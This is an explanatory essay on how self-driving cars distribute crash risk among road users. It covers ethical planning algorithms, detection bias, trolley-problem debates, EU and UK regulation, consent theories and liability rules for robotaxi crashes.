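A self-driving car constantly chooses positions and speeds that make a crash more likely for one person and less likely for another, though it rarely has to choose between two victims. The IEAI, an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, points out that decisions about braking and distance implicitly determine which road users face more risk.

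For example, the more room a car leaves when passing a cyclist, the closer it gets to oncoming traffic. The table gives invented yearly figures for a fleet that passes cyclists a million times a day.

| Gap between car and cyclist | Cyclists hit | Head-on crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| 1.5 metres | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 metres | 1 | 4 | 5 |

A developer who cared only about passengers would have the cars leave 1 metre when passing a cyclist. One who wanted the fewest crashes would choose 1.5 metres, and one who gave priority to cyclists would choose 2. The cars could also wait behind each cyclist until the other lane was clear, which is safer for everyone but slower. Nobody choosing the distance knows who will be hit, and each pass will almost certainly end safely. But over 365 million passes, the distance largely determines whether the people in hospital are cyclists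 or car occupants.

A car's speed and where it stops also affect how risk is shared. Slowing from 30 to 20 miles per hour beside a 100-metre row of parked vans adds about 4 seconds to the passengers' trip and mostly benefits anyone who steps into the road. A taxi that lets its passenger out in a cycle lane pushes cyclists into traffic.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks mundane situations like these raise the hardest ethical questions about self-driving cars. He argues that the city or society has to agree on the answers because the questions concern everyone in a city. Today a developer usually sets the passing gap, either as a number in the planner or through the human driving the planner learns from.

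### A planner that calculates everyone's risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, made these trade-offs explicit. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2023. Their planner repeats four steps:

1. It generates many possible paths and calculates, for each path, the risk to every road user it has detected.
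2. It sorts the paths by validity. It may use a path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk only if nothing better is available.
3. It gives each of the best available paths a cost based on risk, comfort and progress. If no path is fully valid, only risk counts.
4. It follows the cheapest path for one time step and starts again.

The risk to a person is p × H, the probability of a collision times the harm it would do. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and is based on American crash data, with separate formulas for people inside vehicles and people without that protection. It depends on where the impact occurs and on how sharply the collision changes the person's speed:

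Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

Here m and v are the masses and speeds of road users A and B, and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is their relative speed, and the fraction in front makes the change in speed larger for the lighter road user. If a 2,000 kg car moving at 10 m/s hits a cyclist from behind, and the cyclist is moving at 5 m/s and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by 4.8 m/s and the car's by 0.2 m/s. The formula does not include age, sex or any other personal characteristic.

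The risk part of the cost combines four terms:

- **Total risk:** the average risk to everyone detected.
- **Equality:** the average difference in risk between pairs of people.
- **Worst-off:** the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- **Responsibility:** a deduction that makes the planner give less weight to the risk of people who created the danger.

These aims can conflict. Suppose the car can take either of two paths past a cyclist, with risks in arbitrary units.

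| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 4 | 3 |
| Risk to the occupant | 1 | 3 |
| Sum | 5 | 6 |
| Highest individual risk | 4 | 3 |
| Difference | 3 | 0 |

Path A has the lower total risk. Path B is better for the person at greatest risk and spreads risk more equally, but it adds two units to the occupant's risk to remove one from the cyclist's. More engineering data cannot settle which path is right, because people who agree on every number in the table may still disagree about how to combine them.

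Geisslinger and colleagues use harm, not risk, in their worst-off term, which can reverse the term's effect. Suppose the cyclist's risk of 4 on path A comes from an 8-in-a-million chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5, and the risk of 3 on path B comes from a 5-in-a-million chance of a collision with a harm of 0.6. If the occupant would suffer less harm than the cyclist on both paths, the worst-off term favours path A, where the cyclist's harm is lower but the risk is higher.

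The equality term has a different problem. A path C with a risk of 3 for the cyclist and 1 for the occupant would be as good as path B for the cyclist and better for the occupant. But with equal weights on total risk and equality, path C scores 4 (an average of 2 plus a difference of 2) and path B scores 3, and the planner prefers the lower score. Unless other terms changed the result, it would choose path B and triple the occupant's risk without helping anyone. Philosophers call this levelling down. For these two paths, the problem disappears if equality has less than half the weight of total risk.

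Responsibility is the most contentious term. It reduces the weight given to the risk of a pedestrian who breaks a traffic rule, though never to zero. Geisslinger and colleagues hope this will discourage people from stepping in front of automated cars just because they know the cars will stop. They also assign a little responsibility to every motor vehicle because of its mass, which favours people on foot. But they acknowledge that a car can't tell a careless pedestrian from someone running for their life. A small child who runs into the road also breaks a rule, so the term reduces the weight of that child's risk too.

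### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They weighted the principles equally but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users did not react to the car. They compared the planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the car's own risk, and with a standard one that ignored risk.

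Most risks were close to zero, so the analysis compared the 100 highest for each group. The ethical planner produced much lower risks than the selfish one for people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, while the car's own risk stayed about the same. Levelling down therefore probably had little effect in these runs. Vulnerable road users still faced the highest risks, because a collision hurts them more.

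The simulated crashes gave weaker support for the main result, because total harm to other road users was about the same with the ethical and selfish planners. There were too few crashes to refute the main result, but that result relies on the planner's own estimates of risk, which it was designed to reduce. The Technical University of Munich (2023) said it would test the software on the road in a research vehicle.

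In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) criticise the planner for calculating risk only from the automated car's point of view. An automated car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may have precise predictions of both vehicles' paths, so it calculates a low risk. The other driver can't see it coming and may react badly. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore estimate how uncertain each road user is about what the automated car will do, and calculate a second risk from that person's point of view.

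One study compared three planners in 683 simulated scenarios, most of them at T-junctions. The first minimised risk as estimated from the automated car's perspective, the second did so from other road users' perspective, and the third used the average of the two. In one example, the first planner turned left before an approaching car arrived, while the other two waited for it to pass. Compared with the first planner, the averaging planner increased the automated car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The planner that used only other road users' perspective performed worst overall, putting its own car at considerable risk without consistently making others much safer than the averaging planner did.

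A small increase in the car's own risk may therefore greatly reduce the risk to others, but these percentages describe calculated risks, not injuries. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the uncertainty about other road users by hand, because good models of it do not yet exist, and the simulated traffic did not respond to the car. Passengers might also object. Geisslinger and colleagues cite 2016 research by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan on the personal incentive to ride in a car that protects its passengers regardless of the harm to others. That incentive gives companies competing for riders a reason to offer such cars.

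### People whom the software detects less well

Even a planner with ideal principles depends on perception, as the safety proofs do. If the car fails to detect a child, the planner applies its equality and worst-off terms only to the people it did detect. Detecting some road users less reliably than others can therefore shift risk between them without anyone having chosen to do so.

A 2019 study by Wilson and colleagues, cited in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, tested detection models on street images and found them about five percentage points less accurate for pedestrians with darker skin. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four public image collections. Age made the largest difference, with the detectors missing children about 20 percentage points more often than adults.

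A gap of that size in single images could become much larger in traffic. If a detector missed 25% of adults and 45% of children in any one frame, and the frames were independent, it would miss an adult in five frames in a row about once in 1,000 encounters, and a child about once in 54. Real frames are not independent, since poor light or a parked car can spoil all five, so these numbers only illustrate how the gap can grow.

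The measured gaps don't apply directly to robotaxis. Li and colleagues tested research models on camera images, while many robotaxis also use lidar, which measures shape and distance regardless of skin colour. Children fill fewer pixels because they are smaller, so part of the age gap should shrink as the car gets closer. But a car that detects a child later has less time to brake, even if it always detects the child eventually. A developer can measure this delay by recording how far away the car first detects people, with separate results for children, wheelchair users and other groups. Waymo's published crash comparison puts all pedestrians in one category, so outsiders can't use it to compare these groups.

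### The trolley debate in proportion

Much of the public argument has been about a far rarer choice, which is whom a car should hit if it can't avoid hitting somebody. This is a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Basl and Behrends write in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that the question of how to program cars for accidents has dominated both public and academic discussion.

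The best-known research on how risk is shared among road users is the Moral Machine, a website that MIT researchers launched in 2016. It showed visitors 13 illustrated dilemmas in which a car's brakes had failed. In each, the car could stay on course and kill one set of people or animals, or swerve and kill another. The researchers varied the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. They collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

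Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results of the Moral Machine experiment in 2018. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries. The respondents were volunteers, many of them young men, so the totals do not represent world opinion, but they show that a rule based on popular preferences would differ between countries and would often discriminate by age.

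Himmelreich calls extreme situations a distraction and, in the Justice Everywhere interview *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, says that treating unavoidable crashes as trolley problems is a mistake. The scenarios are also technically strange because they need a car that has lost its brakes but can still steer precisely and can predict exactly who will die on each course. A real planner has only uncertain predictions, and braking hard in its own lane is usually the best option. In earlier work, Geisslinger et al. argue that a tram has a default track while a planner actively computes all its paths, so the moral difference between diverting a tram and leaving it alone is hard to apply to a planner.

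Rare events can happen often in a large enough system. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* reports Samuel Schwartz's calculation that if people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide and a real trolley dilemma arises once every 12 billion miles, there will be about 1,000 a year. The rate of one every 12 billion miles is only an assumption. At that rate, Waymo would have had about a 2% chance of meeting even one dilemma in its 271 million miles, and a thousand deaths a year would be less than 0.1% of the world's road deaths. This is enough to justify having a policy for such dilemmas, but not to make them the main subject of driving ethics.

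In 2019, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan gave a better version of the reply by comparing self-driving software to bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some large cars. Bull bars can protect the vehicle while making a collision deadlier for a pedestrian. Across thousands of cars, they change who dies, even though nobody who fits them chooses a victim. On this view, the trolley problem matters because it draws attention to a statistical choice involved in designing any fleet. Himmelreich's everyday cases support much the same conclusion, so the two sides disagree less about what cars should do than about whether the trolley problem helps anyone think about it.

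For real emergencies, Koopman and Widen suggest a simple provisional rule. Once the software predicts that the car will harm someone, it may brake or steer to reduce the harm, but it may not endanger anyone who was not already at risk. A car about to hit a tree would not be allowed to swerve into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They accept that the rule will sometimes lead to more deaths overall, but engineers can implement it and it doesn't require anyone to rank people. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, whose book is reviewed by Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, think the public has to decide such cases for itself.

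### What the rules require

The European Commission's 2022 regulation has three clauses on whom to protect in an emergency. One bans weighing people by personal characteristics, which rules out the preference for sparing the young found in the Moral Machine experiment. Another forbids putting occupants ahead of people outside the car. The third is that the strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should take account of how vulnerable the road users are.

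The ban on using personal characteristics applies only when some risk to life can no longer be avoided, so it doesn't prevent a car from slowing down near children. The clause on people outside the car rules out a selfish planner in an emergency, but it doesn't require the car to put outsiders first. Path A and path B could both comply, depending on why the developer chose them. All three clauses appear under critical traffic scenarios, so they don't directly govern the gap a car leaves when passing in ordinary driving. There, the regulation requires appropriate distances and behaviour that minimises risk around pedestrians and cyclists, but it doesn't specify how to divide the risk.

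An expert group advising the Commission went further in the non-binding recommendations of its 2020 report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. As Koopman and Widen summarise the report, no category of road user should face a greater risk of harm, even if total harm falls. The group also recommended that cars adapt their behaviour to reduce inequalities in risk, for example between drivers and cyclists.

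Britain's sixth draft principle rules out only a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group of road users, which implies that some increases are acceptable. The Department for Transport is stricter in the consultation paper, stating that overall gains should not come at the expense of any group's safety.

The table applies these tests to the opening example.

| Test | Does the change from 100 deaths to 80 pass? |
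|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Yes, because the total falls |
| EU definition of unreasonable risk | Yes, because it concerns the overall level of risk |
| EU expert group, 2020 | No, because pedestrians face more risk |
| Koopman's limit on risk transfer | No, if a 25% increase is "substantive" |
| UK draft principle 6 | Only if a 25% increase is not "disproportionate" |

The EU separately requires that risk not rise in any safety-relevant scenario. Applying this rule might reveal an increase in risk to pedestrians if the manufacturer treats pedestrian crossings as distinct scenarios. A system could meet the "never worse" condition from Families for Safe Streets despite such an increase, because it divides driving by place and conditions, not by who gets hurt.

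Enforcing a limit for each group is also harder than enforcing one for the total. If the underlying risks in the opening example had not changed, total deaths would fall from 100 to 80 or fewer by chance in only about 2% of years, while pedestrian deaths would rise from 40 to 50 or more in about 7%. By the usual 5% standard, one year's figures would be enough to establish the improvement but not the harm to pedestrians. Regulators could detect the shift sooner from injuries, provided that companies report them by type of road user and matching figures are available for human drivers. For smaller groups, such as wheelchair users or road workers, even injuries may be too rare, and regulators would have to rely on detection tests and near misses.

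## Consent, liability and the authority to decide

Passengers accept terms of service when they order a robotaxi, but pedestrians who cross in front of it haven't agreed to anything and could avoid the risk only by staying at home. *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* treats informed consent as a primary question, and proposes that developers set out their ethical position in a structured argument much like a safety case. This lets other people criticise the position, but the developer still has to decide whether fewer injuries overall justify putting people at risk who haven't consented.

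### Three answers from moral philosophy

Consequentialists judge actions by their results, so they can accept deployment without the consent of everyone it puts at risk. Miller, in Changing Lanes, reports often hearing the simplest version of this argument, that society should move to full deployment once automated driving is "even a hair better" than human driving. RAND's model of early deployment quantifies the same idea, and a stronger version would allow extra deaths at first. Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021) warn in *Self-Driving Vehicles* that a low tolerance for driverless crashes may delay systems that would substantially reduce risk. Delay also imposes a risk without consent, for example on people killed by drunk drivers in the meantime.

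The usual objection is that this reasoning ignores who bears the risk. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* explains that, under this reasoning, a large enough gain to one person can always justify a loss to another, and endangering someone else for a benefit is morally no different from endangering yourself for it.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to have risks imposed on them. Other considerations override this right when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Ordinary driving can meet this condition because commuters endanger one another but all benefit from being able to drive to work.

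Contractualists such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon hold that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Johann Frick and others apply this test to people's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt. Suppose a vaccine cuts every child's risk of death from ten in a million to one in a million. A few children will die from the vaccine, but no parent has a good reason to refuse it beforehand. By the same argument, a self-driving fleet that lowers everyone's risk is permissible.

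The three views lead to different conclusions when a fleet raises the risk for some people. The table gives each person's yearly risk of dying on the roads in an invented city of a million people, 100,000 of whom walk but never ride in cars.

| | Human drivers | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who ride and walk (900,000) | 50 in a million | 30 in a million | 20 in a million |
| People who only walk (100,000) | 50 in a million | 40 in a million | 60 in a million |
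| Deaths a year | 50 | 31 | 24 |

Fleet A improves everyone's prospects, so it is better than human driving on all three views. Fleet B saves seven more lives a year than A, but it transfers risk to people who only walk, leaving them worse off than today. A consequentialist chooses B, but Hansson's condition rules it out unless those people gain in some other way, perhaps from cheaper deliveries.

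The simple contractualist argument fails for B too, because some people now have a reason to object. Contractualists can then compare objections one person at a time. If both fleets are available, choosing B over A raises each walker's risk by 20 in a million, while choosing A over B raises each rider's risk by 10 in a million, so the walkers have the stronger objection. But if B is the only alternative to human driving, accepting it raises each walker's risk by 10 in a million, while refusing it leaves each rider's risk 30 in a million higher, so the riders have the stronger objection. A contractualist could then accept B, even though Hansson's condition excludes it. As with other risk transfers, the verdict depends largely on whether the company could have built A.

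### Nobody agreed to human drivers either

A child walking to school never agreed to share the road with tired commuters. If a robotaxi replaces one of those commuters and lowers the child's risk, the child's lack of consent is a stronger objection to the commuter than to the robotaxi. Requiring everyone's consent would also be unworkable, because one refusal in a city of a million would stop buses and ambulances too.

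This reply is convincing for a fleet with a record like Waymo's on city streets. It is much weaker for a system with no record, because nobody yet knows whether the system raises or lowers the child's risk. Koopman and Widen point out that a test vehicle killed someone in 2018, much sooner than one would expect from the death rate for human drivers.

Human drivers also share more of the risk they impose on others. Most are sometimes pedestrians, and they can die in their own crashes or go to prison for reckless ones. A company's shareholders run none of these risks. Yoshida and Koopman, in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, complain that the industry has at times dismissed safety concerns by saying, in effect, that it is willing to accept the risk it imposes on others.

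Still, human driving may not be as fair a system as Hansson's condition requires. Researchers held workshops in three parts of Britain for the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). In Leicester, none of the 14 non-drivers believed that most drivers are careful and competent. People who bear the risks of traffic without driving have reason both to welcome safer cars and to ask what they will get if one hits them.

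### What a good average leaves unpaid

Suppose a self-driving fleet cuts a city's yearly road injuries from 100 to 20. Some of those 20 people would have been unhurt under human driving, because software fails in different situations from people. The lower total may justify letting the fleet operate, but it does not justify the company leaving those people to pay their own medical bills.

Courts already reason this way about human drivers. A driver who runs a red light while drunk is guilty even after 40 years with a clean record, though the record may reduce the sentence. Koopman and Widen write that saving a thousand lives doesn't excuse a homicide.

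A company that has to pay for the 20 injuries its cars cause still gains financially from preventing 80 others. At $100,000 an injury, it owes $2 million, while human drivers who were at fault in all 100 cases would owe $10 million. Making companies pay for their own crashes therefore still favours the safer fleet, unless juries award far more against a company than they would against a motorist.

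### One crash under three legal rules

Koopman and Widen imagine an automated car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian on a marked crossing while its licensed occupant sleeps. In a variation on this case, the car is an empty robotaxi and the pedestrian survives, with $60,000 in medical bills and lost wages.

Her lawyer might first consider negligence. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) lists what a claimant usually has to show: harm, a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and a causal link between the breach and the harm. Negligence is easy to show against a human driver, because under American law an unexcused breach of a traffic rule generally counts as negligence in itself, so footage of the red light would be enough. But the robotaxi has no driver to sue. She could argue that the company developed or tested the software carelessly, though she would then need to find out what its engineers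 did, perhaps years earlier.

Under product liability, a manufacturer that took care can still owe damages for a defective product, but the claimant has to prove the defect. For a design defect, many American courts expect the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, which could mean paying experts to examine code, training data and logs. If the experts cost $150,000, few lawyers would take on a claim worth $60,000.

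Strict liability for the crash itself would spare her this expense. *Driven to Safety* (2017), a report by the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, says that a claimant under strict liability needs to prove only that the wrong occurred and that the defendant is responsible. The group's members would lose some complicated lawsuits under this rule but win more simple ones.

The choice of rule matters even more when nobody has done anything wrong. The last column of the table covers a case in which the pedestrian trips off the kerb too close to the car for any driver or machine to stop.

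| Rule | The car runs a red light | The pedestrian trips into its path |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | She wins if she can show who was careless | She loses |
| Product liability | She wins if she can prove a defect | She loses |
| Strict liability | She wins | She wins, unless the law makes an exception for unavoidable crashes |

Under the first two rules, the victim pays for harm that occurs even when everyone has behaved well. Under strict liability, the company pays for it and can spread the cost over millions of fares. That fits Hansson's condition better, because the people who profit from or enjoy the rides share the cost of the harm. The argument against strict liability is that the company pays for crashes it could not have prevented, which raises fares and may keep some passengers in more dangerous cars.

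### A driver made of software

To simplify the red-light case, Widen and Koopman (2023) propose in *Winning the Imitation Game* that legislatures create a legal category, the "computer driver", which would owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. If it drove negligently, the victim could sue the manufacturer. A jury would only have to decide whether a careful person would have run the light, without examining the software.

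In *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, Koopman (2023) uses a "reasonable driver" as the standard, rather than the average driver. The draft statute requires the care expected of an attentive and unimpaired person in similar circumstances. Product liability would remain available for unusual cases, but Koopman fears that using it for everyday collisions would overwhelm the courts. Germany's ethics commission, by contrast, wanted product liability to govern harm from automated driving.

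Existing rules on shared fault would carry over. If the pedestrian had been looking at her phone and a jury put 30% of the fault on her, most American states would cut her award from $60,000 to $42,000. In the few states that still bar recovery by anyone who shares the fault, she would get nothing. These rules could become a serious problem if companies used their detailed sensor records to find a small mistake by every victim.

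The proposal, like any standard based on human driving, excuses a machine that hits a child whom only a machine could have avoided. The family would still have to prove a defect. A legislature could set a higher duty for machines, but juries know much less about what a careful machine would do than about what a careful person would do.

Cars that switch between human and computer control need an extra rule. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) suggests a period after each handover to a person in which the law cannot treat that person as at fault. Someone who has just looked up from a film needs several seconds to understand the road ahead. Without such a period, a manufacturer could hand over control one second before a crash and blame the person.

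### Who took the blame in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her, and each time it discarded its record of her movement. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. The company had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one.

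Rafaela Vasquez, the only safety driver in the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, was looking at a phone before the crash. The NTSB gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, weak state oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk as contributing factors. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) agrees that an attentive safety driver could have avoided the crash. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, and an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

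Vasquez was not doing the job, which was to watch for hours a machine that usually drove well. People are known to do this badly. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) argues that research on human-automation interaction and earlier aviation accidents had predicted such crashes. It says the standard response from Uber and Tesla is that the accident would never have happened if the driver had paid attention. That may be true of each crash and still be a poor defence of a design that depends on constant attention.

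The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", which AutoVision News explains as a human operator who becomes a component bearing most of the responsibility when the whole system malfunctions. Driverless taxis have no safety driver, but they have remote staff. If the Waymo in Austin had hit a child after a remote assistant wrongly said there was no active school bus, the assistant would have been an obvious person to blame.

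### The law in Britain, the EU and the United States

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines the "user-in-charge" as a person who sits within reach of the controls while an authorised system drives. That person commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. If the car signals the person to take over, the immunity ends when the time allowed runs out. It doesn't cover unpaid tolls, bad parking by someone who then leaves the car, or using the system outside its permitted conditions by deliberately tampering with it. The user also remains responsible for matters such as setting off in an obviously dangerous vehicle. Anyone who claims the immunity has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time.

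Responsibility for the driving moves to an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer. Part 1 of the Act requires every authorised vehicle to have such an entity, which must be reputable, financially sound and able to ensure that the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test. Journeys with no user-in-charge also need a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems. The minister can suspend an authorisation after a single traffic infraction. Operating a driverless vehicle without authorisation and licensed oversight is a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone.

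The law firm Ashfords notes that companies can face fines and orders to provide redress, and criminal liability if false safety information leads to death or serious injury. Cruise's false report to NHTSA shows why such an offence is useful. Britain relies on insurers to compensate victims, a role that another law firm, Shoosmiths, traces to an Act of 2018. When an automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible, so the pedestrian at the red light would not have to investigate any software.

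The EU has kept product liability but made defects easier to prove. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so cars already on sale stay under the 1985 rules. Under the new directive, software counts as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arises from a later update it controls. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant has shown that one is likely but technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

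A manufacturer can escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law excludes this defence. A self-driving company might try to use it for the unknown hazards that ISO 21448 asks developers to search for. It should rarely succeed, because the test is what anyone could have known rather than what the company found. National traffic law may also give victims a claim without the directive. In Germany, for example, a vehicle's keeper is liable for most injuries the vehicle causes, regardless of fault.

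The United States has no national rule on who pays when a self-driving car causes harm. The federal government regulates vehicle equipment, while states regulate drivers, licences and most lawsuits over crashes. Software that drives a car is both equipment and driver. Widen and Koopman designed the computer driver partly to preserve this division, because replacing drivers with equipment would otherwise shift authority from the states to the federal government. States have filled some gaps. Since 2017, Texas has treated the owner of a driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Neither measure provides compensation for injured pedestrians.

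### A fund that pays first

Families for Safe Streets wants the industry to pay crash victims before it argues about fault. The group's *Families Impacted by Traffic Crashes Set the AV Safety Agenda* (2026) calls the plan "a restructuring of who bears risk". As Streetsblog USA sets it out, victims would automatically receive compensation up to a fixed amount from a pooled fund. Carmakers, parts suppliers, software firms, fleet operators and ride-hailing platforms would contribute according to market share and divide the cost among themselves afterwards. Victims could claim more, but the companies could contest the excess.

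The two tiers come from aviation. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline on an international flight is liable for a passenger's injury up to a little over $200,000 without proof of fault. Above that amount, it is liable unless it can show that it was not negligent. The convention protects people who bought a ticket, and the families' plan would give the same protection to pedestrians, who have a stronger claim because they never agreed to the risk.

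Miller supports the two tiers but not the pool. In aviation, each airline carries its own liability and insurance. Suppose two robotaxi companies have equal market shares, and one injures 10 people a year while the other injures 50, at $100,000 per injury. The pool pays out $6 million, and each company contributes $3 million. The safer company pays three times the cost of its own crashes, while the other pays 60% of the cost of its own. The framework suggests adjusting contributions for claims history and risk, which would reduce the subsidy, but Miller thinks it gives too little detail about how to do this.

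Compulsory insurance for each company would avoid the subsidy and could still pay victims quickly. A pool's one clear advantage is that it can pay when a company has gone bankrupt, but a smaller fund could be kept just for that. Brookings has published another proposal for a victim compensation fund, which Congress would establish. Miller sees room for a bargain in which companies accept strict liability in return for more certainty about damages. A cap on damages could provide that certainty, but the most badly injured people would then bear any losses above it.

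### Who should set the threshold

Liability rules determine who pays after a crash, but somebody also has to decide beforehand how much risk to allow. Standards committees, companies and regulators now each make part of that decision, though in the United States companies make most of it before launch.

The argument for leaving the decision to experts is that the subject is difficult and the public reacts to vivid events. Local votes could also produce a patchwork of rules that prevents self-driving cars from traveling between cities, and Los Angeles County alone has 88 cities.

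Expertise can establish how large a risk is, but not who ought to bear it. Experts can also misjudge the size, and Hansson observes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that for a non-expert the chance of such an error may be the largest part of the risk. Suppose engineers put a pedestrian's yearly risk from a new fleet at one in a million, and a resident thinks there is a 5% chance that the true figure is a hundred times higher. The resident's overall estimate is then about six in a million, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the chance that the engineers are wrong. A resident may therefore understand the engineers' estimate and still worry more than they do. An open crash record that independent researchers can check would reduce the part of the risk that comes from possible error.

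The British workshops suggest that people can discuss the threshold sensibly if given time and information. The 84 participants generally thought that government should set the benchmark, and were wary of developers setting or assessing their own. The share who considered "careful and competent" a reasonable standard rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. Part of that rise was probably due to how the organisers presented the phrase, since people accepted it once they understood it to mean better than average. When the Department for Transport's researchers asked what evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 participants chose independent certification or audits and 16 chose real-world crash data. The group was small and not a representative sample, but its members seem to have wanted elected politicians to set the standard and independent experts to check it.

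Under the British Act, the minister must consult bodies representing businesses, road users and road safety when preparing the statement of safety principles. The first statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it, and the minister cannot authorise any vehicle until then. Revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects. The weakness is that the draft principles set no numerical limit on risk, and the Act defines "safely" as "to an acceptably safe standard". Parliament will therefore vote on wording that leaves the minister and officials to decide how much risk to allow.

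American disputes have mostly been about which level of government decides. AV START, a 2018 bill in Congress, would have replaced existing safety rules at every level with a federal standard and allowed each manufacturer 100,000 vehicles within three years, according to Streetsblog's *Congress Can’t Let Self-Driving Car Makers Treat People as Guinea Pigs* (2018). It never became law, and states have continued to write their own rules. Texas barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles in 2017, so officials in Austin could only ask Waymo to keep its cars away from school buses.

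In August 2023, a California state commission voted to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. City officials, including the fire chief, had objected that the cars were obstructing emergency crews. Eleven weeks later the state suspended Cruise, while Waymo later built the best safety record in the industry. The city was right about the obstruction and had good reason to distrust Cruise, but a local ban on both companies would also have kept out the safer one.

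San Francisco's officials knew things that the state commission did not, chiefly how often stalled robotaxis had blocked fire engines. This local knowledge is a good reason to give cities control over particular places and times, such as fire scenes, school streets at the start and end of the day, and roads closed for events. It is a weaker reason to let each city set its own acceptable death rate, because cities have no better data on deaths than states do, and the people who would benefit from a safer fleet may live outside the city.
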